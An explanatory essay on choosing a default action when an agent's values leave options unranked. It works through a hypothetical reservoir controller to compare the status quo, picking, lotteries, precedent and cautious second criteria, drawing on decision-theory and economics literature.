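# Choosing a default action when incomplete values rank no option above the others

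## What a default has to decide when the ranking is incomplete

An agent has incomplete values when, for some pairs of options, it neither ranks one above the other nor ranks them as equal. This can happen to a person torn between two careers, a government weighing a historic site against a hospital, or a machine with two objectives and no rate of exchange between them. Textbook economics usually rules this out with an axiom called completeness, which requires any two options to be either ranked or tied. Economists and philosophers who drop the axiom have to consider what an agent does when no option ranks above all the others, since something will happen anyway. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, used the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that an agent may have to choose before it has finished judging, or without ever finishing. A default rule determines what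 the agent does when its ranking doesn't settle the choice.

### Ranking by agreement

The usual model treats incomplete values as several complete sets of values held at once. *Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters* (Mandler, 2025) describes a person who finds several preference orderings reasonable and commits to a ranking only where all of them agree. An admissible value function is any way of scoring the options that is consistent with the agent's values. One option dominates another if every admissible value function scores it at least as high and at least one scores it higher. Two options are equal if every admissible value function gives them the same score, and incomparable if some score the first higher while others score the second higher. For any pair of options, exactly one of these holds: one dominates the other, they are equal, or they are incomparable. An option is undominated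 if no other available option dominates it.

Mathematicians call a ranking of this kind a partial order. It is transitive (if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z), but it leaves some pairs unranked. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, represents such a ranking with a set U of utility functions, where x ranks at least as high as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. Leonetti credits Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley with showing that a rational agent need not have complete preferences. The paper proves that such a set exists for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from a finite or countable set of outcomes, provided the agent's ranking is transitive, meets a continuity condition, and does not change when the agent blends both lotteries in the same proportion with a third. The result can fail with uncountably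 many outcomes, but for most purposes an incomplete ranking can be treated as agreement among value functions without losing anything.

### A reservoir with one gate

Suppose a controller operates the only gate of a reservoir. Water released through the gate keeps the river below alive, and water held back supplies farms through a canal. It is spring, and the reservoir is slowly rising. The controller scores each option out of ten for river life and again for farm supply. Both scores are admissible value functions, and the controller's values don't determine how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

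| Option | What the controller does | River life | Farm supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Keeps the present release | 5 | 5 |
| N | Sends no command, so the gate drifts shut | 2 | 8 |
| L | Holds the lake at today's level | 8 | 2 |
| P | Closes the gate on a schedule | 3 | 9 |
| Q | Holds the level with timed releases | 9 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but the conflict is familiar. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) concerns two reservoirs on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. It describes the central trade-off as one between the harm from cutting water deliveries and the need to keep water in storage.

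P dominates N, since closing the gate on a schedule scores one point more on each measure than letting it drift shut. Q dominates L by the same margin. That leaves K, P and Q. Q is the best of these for the river, followed by K and then P, and the order is reversed for the farms. P and Q differ by six points on each measure. K, P and Q are therefore undominated and mutually incomparable.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option maximal if no available option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. K, P and Q are all maximal, but none is optimal. How much this matters depends on what justifies a choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, someone who thinks that only an optimal option can be a justified choice must conclude that the controller has no justified choice.

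P still beats N if the controller holds a compromise between the two scores. Give river life a weight w between 0 and 1 and farm supply the remaining 1 − w. P then scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w, while N scores 8 − 6w, so P stays one point ahead whatever w is. Likewise, Q scores 3 + 6w against 2 + 6w for L. In general, if one option scores at least as high as another on both measures, it scores at least as high on every weighted average of them, because non-negative weights preserve the inequality. Adding these weighted averages to the admissible value functions therefore doesn't change the ranking. Leonetti shows more generally that two sets of utility functions yield the same ranking of lotteries only if they generate the same set once we add all their averages, positive rescalings and shifts by a constant, together with the limits of these.

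If the controller could rule out every w below 0.4 or above 0.6, P and Q would each score at least 5.4 on every remaining average. K scores 5 on all of them, so P and Q would both dominate it, but they would still be incomparable with each other.

Even with no restriction, no weighted average puts K on top, because P beats it wherever w is below two-thirds and Q beats it wherever w is above one-third. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a stricter test called E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed for agents unsure of the probabilities. It keeps only the options that come out best on at least one of the candidate probability distributions. Applied to weights instead of probabilities, it would rule out K and leave P and Q. K does pass the more permissive test of dominance, so anyone who favors keeping the present release is relying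 on that test, at least in this example.

### Incomparable is not equal

Two options can be incomparable without being tied, as N and K are in the table. N is better for the farms, and K is better for the river. P is one point better than N on each score. If N and K were equal, anything better than N would also be better than K, so P would be better than K. But K is still better for the river than P, by 5 to 3, so P does not rank above K.

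Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, a name Ruth Chang gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces versions of it for preferences back to the 1950s. Mandler makes the related point that if we declared all unranked pairs equal, equality would no longer carry over from one pair to the next: N would equal K and K would equal P, but P would still be better than N. In practice, a small bonus added to one of two equal options settles the choice, whereas two incomparable options can remain incomparable after one of them gets a bonus.

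An agent cannot tell from a list of undominated options which of the two situations it is in. Wang (2025) makes this objection in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* to software that optimises several objectives by finding the options where no objective can be improved without worsening another. Two options on that list may be incomparable or equal, or one may be clearly better. In the reservoir case, if the only admissible value function were the plain average of the two scores, P and Q would be strictly equal at 6 each, but the table would look the same. The agent therefore also needs to know which ways of combining the scores are admissible.

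Philosophers disagree about what makes options incomparable. Some think the options have a ranking the agent doesn't know, others that "better" is vague, and others that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The agent needs a default on any of these views. Sen notes that a ranking may be incomplete only until the agent learns more or thinks further, and that advising the agent to find out more doesn't answer the question of what to do when the decision has to be made.

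### Four things called "doing nothing"

"Do nothing", a common first reaction when no option ranks above the others, could describe three of the controller's five options in the table, or a fourth that the table leaves out.

The most literal reading is the null action, in which the controller issues no command at this step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on how to stop AI agents from causing needless disruption, assumes such an action, with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. For this gate, the null action is N. The gate needs a signal to stay open, so it closes and the river below loses most of its water.

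K is to continue the present policy, which here means the controller keeps sending the usual signal. This reading also arises in American environmental law, which requires federal agencies to compare their plans with a "no action" alternative. In *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), guidance it has since withdrawn, the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies that where a management plan is already running, "no action" means no change from current management. It said that analysing no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise". A present policy can also expire. The operating guidelines for Lake Powell and Lake Mead expire in 2026, and after four years of talks the seven states of the basin had not agreed on long-term replacements. Continuing as before would have taken a new decision, but the Bureau of Reclamation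 still assessed a No Action Alternative alongside five others.

L preserves the present state, and it may require the most action of the three. Inflow changes from hour to hour, so holding the lake at today's level means repeatedly adjusting the gate to let out exactly what comes in. Krakovna and colleagues call the corresponding standard of comparison the starting state baseline, which is the state the environment was in when the agent began.

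The world without the agent is the course of events in which nobody ever installed the controller. A keeper might have worked the gate by hand instead, and the lake might now be at a different level. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) take this reading for AI systems, comparing the world with the AI running to a probability distribution over worlds in which no one ever successfully turned it on. The Council on Environmental Quality took a similar approach to proposed projects, where "no action" means that the project does not go ahead. Agencies then had to count what other people would predictably do instead. If refusing a railway would lead to a new road and more trucks, the analysis had to include the trucks. But an agency can refuse a railway, whereas the controller has no command that would make it never have existed.

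So a baseline, meaning whatever the options are compared against, need not be one of the options. The Bureau of Reclamation's draft Colorado River statement lists "alternatives and a comparative baseline" together as parts of its method, which allows the two to differ. Similarly, "status quo" can mean a course of action, such as the present release (K in the table), or a state of the world, such as today's lake level (L). K and L are three points apart on each score.

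### What a default rule takes as input

Any default rule that respects the agent's values needs the list of available options and the admissible value functions, from which the dominance relations follow. In the reservoir case, these inputs are enough to eliminate N and L but not to choose among K, P and Q. For that, the rule needs another input, or it must leave the choice to chance or whim. The extra input may be an option chosen in advance. Cailloux and Destercke mention a model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok in which the agent falls back on a designated status quo whenever incomparability arises. The input may also be a record of the agent's earlier choices, or the name of someone else who can decide.

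There are four main positions on what the rule should be. Under the inertia rule, the controller leaves the status quo, here the action of continuing the present release, only for an option that dominates it, and so stays with K. Picking allows the controller to take K, P or Q without a reason to prefer it to the other two. Deferral passes the choice to another person or a later time, such as the water board's meeting next month, but someone must still decide what the gate does until then. The fourth position is to take the null action, on the view that an agent that can't rank its options shouldn't intervene. At this reservoir the null action is N, which is worse than P for both the river and the farms.

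## The case for keeping the status quo

The inertia rule began as a way to handle uncertainty about facts, and economists later applied it to conflicts between values. In their work, the status quo is an option the agent already has and can keep, such as a mug it owns or a course of action it is following. In the reservoir example, the status quo is K, the present release, not the state of the lake.

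### Bewley's theory

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, wanted a rigorous form of the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. The standard theory gives an agent one probability distribution over what might happen, so it can rank any two gambles by their expected payoffs. Bewley dropped the completeness axiom from that theory. The resulting agent has a set of distributions, and it prefers one gamble to another only if the expected payoff is higher on every distribution in the set. With u for utility, C for the set, and E_p for the expected value under distribution p, it prefers f to g exactly when

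E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), option f is at least as good as option g if the smallest value of E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)] over the agent's set of probability distributions p is not negative. The agent therefore only has to check the distribution least favorable to f relative to g. This kind of ranking often doesn't determine a choice. Bewley filled the gap by assuming inertia, meaning that the agent keeps its status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

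Suppose the reservoir controller can't tell whether the spring will be dry. The present release is worth 5 either way, while a new schedule is worth 9 in a dry spring and 3 in a wet one. If the chance of a dry spring is p, the new schedule has an expected value of 3 + 6p, which is above 5 when p is above one-third. If the controller considers every p from 0.3 to 0.7, the new schedule's expected value ranges from 4.8 to 7.2. The controller keeps the present release because some of these values are below 5, even though most of them favor the change. If better forecasts raised the lowest p to 0.4, the lowest expected value would be 5.4 and the controller would switch. The wider the set of distributions, the harder it is to leave the status quo. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, shows how to choose the set for a standard regression model by fixing a degree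 of uncertainty aversion.

Bewley treated the rationality of keeping the status quo as a central question, and the published version of the theory, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), gives three precise forms of the inertia assumption and defends its rationality. Incompleteness makes a defense possible. Someone with a complete ranking who turns down a better option is making a mistake. But Bewley thought that uncertainty might leave an agent unable to rank its options, as Ortoleva explains in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (2008). Such an agent can stay where it is without turning down anything it considers better. Ortoleva adds that people may be more familiar with the status quo and so worry less about making a mistake by keeping it.

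While Bewley assumed incompleteness and inertia, Ortoleva starts from axioms about how a person's choices favor the status quo. Ortoleva proves that such a person must act as if they had a set of probability distributions and left the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them.

The reasoning about many probabilities extends easily to many value functions. Ortoleva's agent leaves the status quo only for an improvement on every probability distribution, and the agent in Masatlioglu and Ok's status quo model requires an improvement on every utility function. In the reservoir example, if p is the weight on river life instead of the chance of a dry spring, option Q, the timed releases, has a weighted score of 3 + 6p and the present release still scores 5. The arithmetic is the same, and so is the verdict for any given range of p. But by summer the controller will know whether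 the spring was dry, whereas it may never learn the right weight for river life. Inertia from incomplete values may therefore be permanent, even though inertia from uncertainty can fade as evidence arrives.

A rule can also be too cautious. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022) study an agent that moves only if the new option's lowest expected value is above the old one's highest. Suppose the status quo is worth 3 in a dry spring and 9 in a wet one, the alternative is worth 4 and 10, and the agent considers every probability of a wet spring from 0.4 to 0.6. The alternative is one point better in either kind of spring. But its lowest expected value is 6.4 and the status quo's highest is 6.6, so this agent refuses it. Bewley's agent accepts it, because it compares the two options under the same probability each time.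 Echenique and colleagues use their rule to explain why people sometimes miss options that are better in every circumstance, for example when they overbid in auctions. An agent that wants to respect its own values should use Bewley's comparison.

### Mandler's protective argument

So far the argument shows only that keeping the status quo is permissible, not why the controller should keep K instead of tossing a coin between K, P and Q. One reason, from the economist Michael Mandler, is that an agent that swaps freely between options it can't rank may end up with something worse than it started with.

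Suppose the controller accepts any change that it doesn't rank as worse. It starts with K, the present release, which scores 5 for the river and 5 for the farms. In April it can switch to P, the scheduled closure, which scores 3 and 9. P is incomparable with K, so the controller switches. In May it can return to the present release, but the changeovers have wasted water, so the release now scores only 4 and 4. That is still better than P for the river, so the controller doesn't rank it as worse than P and switches back. The controller never switched to an option that it ranked lower, but K, its original option, dominates the one it has now.

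A controller following the inertia rule never makes the first swap, because P doesn't dominate K. More generally, the rule allows only swaps to an option that dominates the current one. Dominance is transitive, so after any series of swaps the controller holds either its original option or one that dominates it.

In *Economics without Preferences*, whose *Introduction* sets out a version of this swap sequence, Mandler makes the stronger claim that no other trading strategy would have led the agent to something better than its final holding. Suppose the agent refused an offer z that dominates its final holding. The final holding is either what the agent held when z was offered or something that dominates it. So z also dominated what the agent held then, and the rule would have required the agent to accept z. This proof assumes that the agent gets the same offers whatever it holds. If a refusal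 closes off later offers, inertia can make the agent miss gains, and Mandler (2005) discusses such cases in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*.

The free-swapping controller acts on what decision theorists call a justifiable preference, which treats one option as at least as good as another if at least one admissible value function ranks it so. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* compares this with Bewley's ranking, which requires every admissible function to do so. Justifiable preferences are complete but not transitive, while Bewley's are transitive but not complete. In the swap sequence, the spoiled K is justifiably as good as P, and P is justifiably as good as K, but the spoiled K is not as good as K. Mandler argues that the harm comes from giving up transitivity. The classic illustration is the money pump, in which an agent that prefers x to y,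 y to z and z to x pays a small sum for each exchange and repeats the cycle forever.

Economists have often suspected that inertia has the same fault. A controller that follows the rule keeps K when K is the status quo, and keeps P when P is. If we infer its preferences from its choices, it looks indifferent between K and P, and between P and the spoiled K. Yet it always chooses K over the spoiled K. These inferred preferences are intransitive and look irrational. Mandler replies that choice and preference differ here. The controller's judgments about which options are better are transitive throughout, and the intransitive pattern appears only because its choices also depend on which option it started with.

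The usual alternative is that a person's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this turns one person into a different agent for each possible endowment, so no one can say whether a trade has made that person better or worse off. If preferences are incomplete but unchanging, the comparison still makes sense, because K dominates the spoiled K whichever of the two the person owns. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, a later chapter of the book, concludes that the attachment to the status quo that behavioral economists have documented follows from rationality rather than violating it.

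The argument applies to sequences of choices. A controller that will choose only once faces no later swap, so K, P and Q are equally safe for it. Mandler calls inertia the simplest protection, but an agent could also avoid the spoiled K by remembering its past choices and staying consistent with them. Inertia can also harm a whole society. Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that defer to the status quo may never learn whether an innovation is better.

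### Choosing among improvements

Suppose engineers add a second gate to the reservoir, which makes two new options possible: R, which scores 6 for the river and 7 for the farms, and T, which scores 8 for the river and 6 for the farms. Both dominate K, so the controller should switch away from K, but Bewley's inertia rule doesn't settle which one to take because R and T are incomparable with each other.

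Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, gave a rule that does. If nothing dominates the status quo, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent discards every option that fails to dominate the status quo and chooses among the rest by a second criterion, which ranks them completely. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, derive an equivalent rule from simpler axioms for a finite set of options. Let x be the status quo and u₁, …, u_k the agent's value functions. The agent chooses the available option y that

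maximizes u₁(y) + … + u_k(y), subject to uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i.

The second criterion is the sum of the scores, which is 13 for R and 14 for T, so the controller moves to T. If the second criterion were a weighted average, the controller would choose T when river life had a weight above one-third and R when it was lower. The controller therefore uses the second criterion to choose between options that its values don't rank, but only among options that improve both measures.

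Comparing each option with the status quo differs from falling back on it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes an agent that wants to stick with its default whenever no single option is best on every attribute. With K, R and T available, no option is best for both the river and the farms, so that agent would stay with K, even though R and T are both better than K on each measure. Masatlioglu and Ok's agent avoids this mistake because it compares each option with K.

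Under their rule, the controller keeps K, which has a sum of 10, even though its second criterion ranks P and Q higher, with sums of 12 each. The protective argument can't explain this, because an agent that always maximized the sum would have a complete and transitive ranking and would never fall for the swap sequence either. Masatlioglu and Ok describe the status quo as a psychological constraint on an otherwise ordinary maximizer, which is reasonable as an account of how people behave. As advice to an agent with incomplete values, the rule needs the further premise that the second criterion is good enough to choose between two improvements, but not to justify a loss on any admissible value function.

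One of the axioms in the 2013 paper limits how far a bad status quo can affect a choice. Under this axiom, someone deciding between a job in Boston and a job in San Diego, whose status quo is to decline both and become homeless, should choose as if there were no status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok admit that this example makes the axiom look better than it might otherwise, because if the status quo were a job in New York that the person would certainly leave, it might still affect how they compared Boston and San Diego. They report experiments in which between 75% and 85% of subjects satisfied the axiom.

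### Missing preferences or loss aversion

People favor what they already have. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Masatlioglu and Ok recount, about half of the participants chose one good over another when they started with neither, but around 90% kept that good when they were given it at the start. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found that status quo bias was strong enough to change the average subject from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Ortoleva cites a study in which people kept a gamble with unknown odds when they could have exchanged it for one with known odds, although people usually prefer known odds.

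The most common explanation for why people keep what they have is loss aversion, which means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. On this account, an owner asks a high price for a mug because selling it feels like a loss. Mandler's *Introduction* explains the behavior without assuming any special feeling about losses. Suppose someone's admissible valuations of a mug run from $7 to $11. If they own it, they will sell only for more than $11, since at any lower price the sale would be a mistake under at least one of those valuations. If they don't own it, they will buy only for less than $7. In effect, they trade only when every admissible valuation favors it.

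Asking people who have nothing to lose helps separate the two explanations. *Choices Without Preferences* (*Psychological Review*, November 2025) reports a study in which 470 undergraduates looked at a picture of a university mug and each gave a single cutoff price, in one of four versions. Sellers imagined owning the mug and gave the lowest price they would accept for it, while buyers gave the highest price they would pay. The other two groups imagined choosing between the mug and some money, without owning the mug first. One group gave the smallest amount they would take instead of the mug, and the other gave the largest amount they would turn down for the mug. Those last two amounts should be the same for anyone with a precise valuation.

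The analysis covered 464 responses, after the researchers excluded answers that were imprecise or not below $50.

| Task | Students | Mean cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the mug above this price | 115 | $11.23 |
| Buy the mug below this price | 118 | $7.02 |
| Take the money above this amount | 116 | $9.50 |
| Take the mug below this amount | 115 | $7.36 |

The gap between sellers and buyers was $4.21 (p < .001). The gap between the two groups of choosers was about half as large, at $2.14 (p = .01). Simple loss aversion predicts no gap among choosers, because they give up nothing they own. Incomplete preferences predict one if people hesitate to commit to a choice inside the range where their valuation is unsettled.

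The researchers took their wording from an earlier study of vague words. On average, its Italian participants put the shortest tall man at 181.5 centimeters and the tallest man who was not tall at 160.5. People seem reluctant to call a man of 170 centimeters either tall or not tall. On this reading, the choosers were similarly reluctant to say they would take either the mug or the money when the amount was around $8. *Choices Without Preferences* attributes the endowment effect, the gap between selling and buying prices, to caution in carrying out a choice rather than to how people evaluate losses.

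The choosers' result is good evidence that something besides loss aversion contributes to the gap, but it doesn't rule out loss aversion as a contributor. The gap was $2.07 wider among traders than among choosers, and extra reluctance to lose the mug would produce such a difference. The difference fell short of the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .079), so it leaves room for loss aversion without establishing it. The students also only imagined owning the mug, and real ownership might make losses matter more. Each student gave only one number, so the experiment compared the averages of different groups and didn't measure any one person's range of valuations.

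Masatlioglu and Ok also argue that the standard form of loss aversion can make people leave the status quo too easily. In one version, gaining a mug counts for 1, losing one counts for −2, and a gain of m dollars counts for m^0.8, so each further dollar matters less. Someone who starts with nothing prefers a mug and $100, which scores about 40.81, to no mug and $103, which scores about 40.76. Once they have the mug and the $100, the model measures gains and losses from there. Giving up the mug for $3 more now scores −2 + 3^0.8, or about 0.41. This is above zero, so they would trade away what they had just chosen. This happens because an extra $3 adds little to a gain of $100 but counts for much more as a separate gain. Masatlioglu and Ok's own rule never produces this reversal.

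It is harder to tell whether evidence from outside the laboratory supports loss aversion or incomplete preferences. Masatlioglu and Ok cite findings that the gap between buying and selling prices disappears among experienced traders, and they count this against loss aversion. But their 2005 rule also implies a gap, so an explanation based on incomplete preferences must also assume that experience narrows the range of valuations. That is plausible for goods with a market price, but less so for a choice between a river and farms. Experiments in which people could pay a small cost to avoid choosing also support incomplete preferences. *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports that a model with incomplete preferences explained subjects' choices and deferrals better than the standard model of rational choice did.

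### Where the status quo comes from

Someone must identify the status quo before the inertia rule can be applied, because the options and value functions don't determine it. Masatlioglu and Ok assume that it is observable, as a person's initial holdings or default option, and say they have little to offer on reference points such as aspirations. This causes no trouble with a mug. At the reservoir, if the status quo is continuing the present release, K, the controller keeps K. If it is holding the lake at today's level, L, the controller moves to Q, because Q dominates L. The options and scores are the same in both cases, so whoever names the status quo partly determines the decision.

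One reply is that a theory of choice may take a reference option as given, just as it takes the list of options as given. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study choices that must be at least as good as some reference alternative, whatever it is. Game theorists already use this condition with the status quo as the reference, and call it individual rationality. This reply is a fair defense of the rule's logic, but it doesn't help a controller choose between K and L as its reference.

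Mandler's argument is a better reply, at least on safety. The proof that inertia protects the agent doesn't depend on any fact about K, so it holds for any starting point, provided that the agent afterwards moves only to options that dominate its current one. A mistaken choice of status quo can therefore change the outcome, but it can't lead to one that the starting point dominates.

This protection fails if the status quo changes in some other way. Suppose the controller's signal drops out for a day and the gate drifts shut, so that the present course of action is now N. When the signal returns, P dominates N but K doesn't, so the controller moves to P and never restores the release it had been protecting. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify that an accident doesn't create a new status quo, which is another rule the theory doesn't supply.

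Masatlioglu and Ok also allow for choices with no status quo, where their agent applies the second criterion to every available option. Of the original five options at the reservoir, P and Q tie for the highest sum, 12, so the controller would still have to take one without a reason to prefer it to the other.

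## The case for picking any undominated option

An agent makes a mistake by its own standards if it takes an option when a better one was available. On the permissive view, this is the only way a single choice can go wrong. No available option dominates P, closing the gate on a schedule, so the reservoir controller does nothing wrong by choosing it. The same is true of Q and of K, keeping the present release. The controller may stay with K, but it doesn't need a special reason to switch to P or Q.

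Even Bewley, who introduced the inertia assumption, thinks an agent can show a preference for one undominated option over another without contradicting the theory. Bewley takes rationality to mean that an agent's behavior serves its preferences wherever it has them, not that preferences generate everything it does. Choices between undominated options may then be erratic, or even intransitive, without being irrational, because the agent isn't pursuing a goal when it makes them. Mandler's swap sequence shows that erratic picks can still leave the agent worse off, so it matters how the agent picks.

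A comparison with the law helps explain why the status quo might deserve no special treatment. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) point out in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that a criminal court acquits by default if it cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court treats the two parties more evenly and has no obvious default, but it still has to rule for one of them. The presumption of innocence rests on a judgment that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Nothing in the controller's two scores supports a similar judgment in favor of the present release, so on the permissive view the controller's position is closer to the civil court's.

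### Picking and choosing

The word "picking" comes from *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, under which people choose when "the differences in one's preferences" determine which alternative they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one. You would rather have a candy than none, so you take one, even though Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things because a choice must have some reason.

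K, P and Q don't quite fit this definition, because they are incomparable, whereas the candies are tied. Applying the idea of picking to incomparable options therefore extends it. In both cases, though, the agent has no overall reason to take one option rather than another.

Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing also need different justifications. To justify picking P, the controller has to show only that no available option dominates it, not that P is better than K and Q. Stone adds that when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent must rely on some causal process unrelated to reasons. In a person this might be a whim. A computer program might take the first undominated option on its list. Whoever put the list in order would then have determined what happens to the river, perhaps without realizing it.

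### Drawing lots

A lottery makes explicit what causes the choice. The controller could use a random number generator to give K, P and Q a one-third chance each. This method needs no memory and no further view about rivers or farms, and anyone can check afterwards that the draw was fair. Bouacida and Foucart note that economists widely accept randomization as the fairest way to break ties, but K, P and Q are not tied.

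People also randomize when they could choose. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave subjects lists of questions in which one alternative stayed the same while the other varied, and let them randomize between the two in any question. Most subjects randomized in most questions, over very large ranges of values. If they had randomized only when the two alternatives were exactly tied, the ranges would have been narrow, because a small improvement breaks a tie. Incomparability would explain the wide ranges, but so would a preference for hedging.

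Allowing lotteries can change which options are undominated. A fair coin toss between P and Q gives the river and the farms an expected score of 6 each, halfway between 3 and 9. The coin toss therefore dominates K, which scores 5 on both, and the three-way draw, which has expected scores of about 5.7. A controller that may randomize should therefore leave K out of the draw. This assumes that the scores can be meaningfully averaged. If they only rank outcomes, or if a river that sinks to 3 never recovers, a half chance of 9 might not make up for a half chance of 3.

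A common objection is that tossing a coin seems wrong when the stakes are high. The standard example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks arbitrary picking often seems unfitting in a case like this, but is entirely appropriate when someone can't decide between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday.

High stakes give an agent a reason to think longer and gather more information. But if the student has done all that and still ranks neither option above the other, the importance of the decision doesn't provide a reason to prefer one. Ullmann-Margalit says explicitly that picking need not be trivial, since it is defined by the balance of reasons rather than the size of the stakes. Part of the discomfort may come from suspecting that someone who tosses a coin stopped thinking too soon. The agent may also have a duty to the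 people affected, since farmers who lose their water could reasonably ask for a better explanation than a coin toss. An agent could accept that duty and still think picking permissible, but would then need a method that gives those people more of an answer.

### Following precedent

Under the precedent rule, the controller picks freely the first time and then treats its past picks, and what follows from them, as binding. Suppose it picks P this spring. If K, P and Q are all available next spring, it picks P again. It can tell the farmers and the river's defenders that it treats like cases alike, although it can't explain why it picked P the first time.

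To follow this rule, an agent must remember its picks and have some account of what follows from them. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a client who, under time pressure, arbitrarily chose f over g and g over h, and now wants to choose h over f. The client tells a consultant that nobody should build theories on such decisions. The consultant replies that "the very fact that they were made indicates a certain commitment", and that the client will be in trouble if the choices form a cycle. The paper therefore requires even arbitrary picks to be transitive. Once the controller has picked P over K, it must also pick P over anything that K dominates. It can't then switch to a worse version of K that scores 4 and 4, although its values alone would have allowed that.

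Other inferences are more doubtful. Suppose a controller has picked P over Q, and engineers then devise a compromise, M, that scores 6 for the river and 6 for the farms, exactly halfway between P and Q. If the earlier pick had revealed a weight for the river, the controller would have to take P over M, because every weight that puts P above Q also puts P above M. But the pick was arbitrary and revealed no weight. In a similar example from Gilboa and colleagues, the client rejects the inference because the earlier judgment was only a default, and they accept this. Transitivity alone does not rule out taking M. A strict version of the precedent rule would soon give the controller a nearly complete set of values, all derived from one arbitrary pick.

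*Choices Without Preferences* makes the psychologists' case for the rule by dividing the theory of rational choice in two. Preference theory covers what the agent values, and "implementation theory" covers how it acts on those values when they are incomplete. The paper counts coherent arbitrariness, in which a person's first answer is arbitrary and later answers are consistent with it, as an effective way to implement incomplete preferences, though it is usually listed as a human failing. It counts the conservatism of the inertia rule as another. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, likewise favors deliberate selection over lotteries, because systematically randomizing between incomparable options can lose an agent money over a chain of choices.

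### A second criterion

The controller could also complete its ranking with a further rule. Gilboa and colleagues make this idea precise for an agent that knows how good each outcome would be but not how likely it is. The agent has two rankings. The first includes a judgment only if the agent could convince others that it is right. This ranking may be incomplete and, like Bewley's, requires agreement among all the probability distributions in the agent's set, C. The second contains judgments that nobody could convince the agent are wrong. It must be complete because the agent acts on it.

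Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires the second ranking to put option f at least as high as option g whenever the first does. Caution applies when f has a sure payoff and g an uncertain one: unless the first ranking puts g at least as high as f, the second must put f at least as high as g. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, together with standard axioms, these conditions make the agent judge each option by its worst expected payoff. In the second ranking, f is at least as good as g exactly when

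min E_p[u(f)] ≥ min E_p[u(g)], taking each minimum over all p in C.

If we use the controller's two scores in place of the probability distributions, K's lowest score is 5, while P and Q each have a lowest score of 3, so the cautious controller selects K. The inertia rule also selects K, but because K was already in place. If P had been in place at the start, the inertia rule would have kept P, while the cautious controller would have moved to K.

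The second ranking, which compares lowest scores, can fail to rule out a dominated option. A careless version of P that scored 3 and 8 would tie with P because their lowest scores are the same, even though P dominates it. The controller should therefore discard dominated options before it applies caution.

Caution is hard to defend as a requirement of reason, and Gilboa and colleagues call it "quite extreme". If an agent considers every probability distribution possible, caution makes it choose a sure payoff of zero over an option that pays 1 in every circumstance except one, where it loses a tiny amount. There are other ways to complete an incomplete ranking. Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, studies an agent that can fully evaluate only simple gambles, and so brackets each complicated gamble between a simple one that is never better and a simple one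 that is never worse. A cautious agent values the complicated gamble at the lower bound and a reckless agent at the upper bound. If the controller were similarly reckless and ranked options by their highest scores, P and Q would tie at 9 and K would come last. The cautious and reckless completions both preserve every comparison in the incomplete ranking, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than that ranking.

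Critics usually object that a second criterion brings back the precision that the agent's values lacked. This objection is stronger for conflicting values than for unknown probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the agent can rank all sure outcomes, so expected payoffs under different distributions are in the same units. The controller's two scores have no common unit. If we mark one of them out of twenty instead of ten, the cautious choice changes even though every dominance relation stays the same.

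| How the scores are marked | Lowest score of K | Lowest score of P | Lowest score of Q | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both out of ten | 5 | 3 | 3 | K |
| Farm supply out of twenty | 5 | 3 | 6 | Q |
| River life out of twenty | 5 | 6 | 3 | P |

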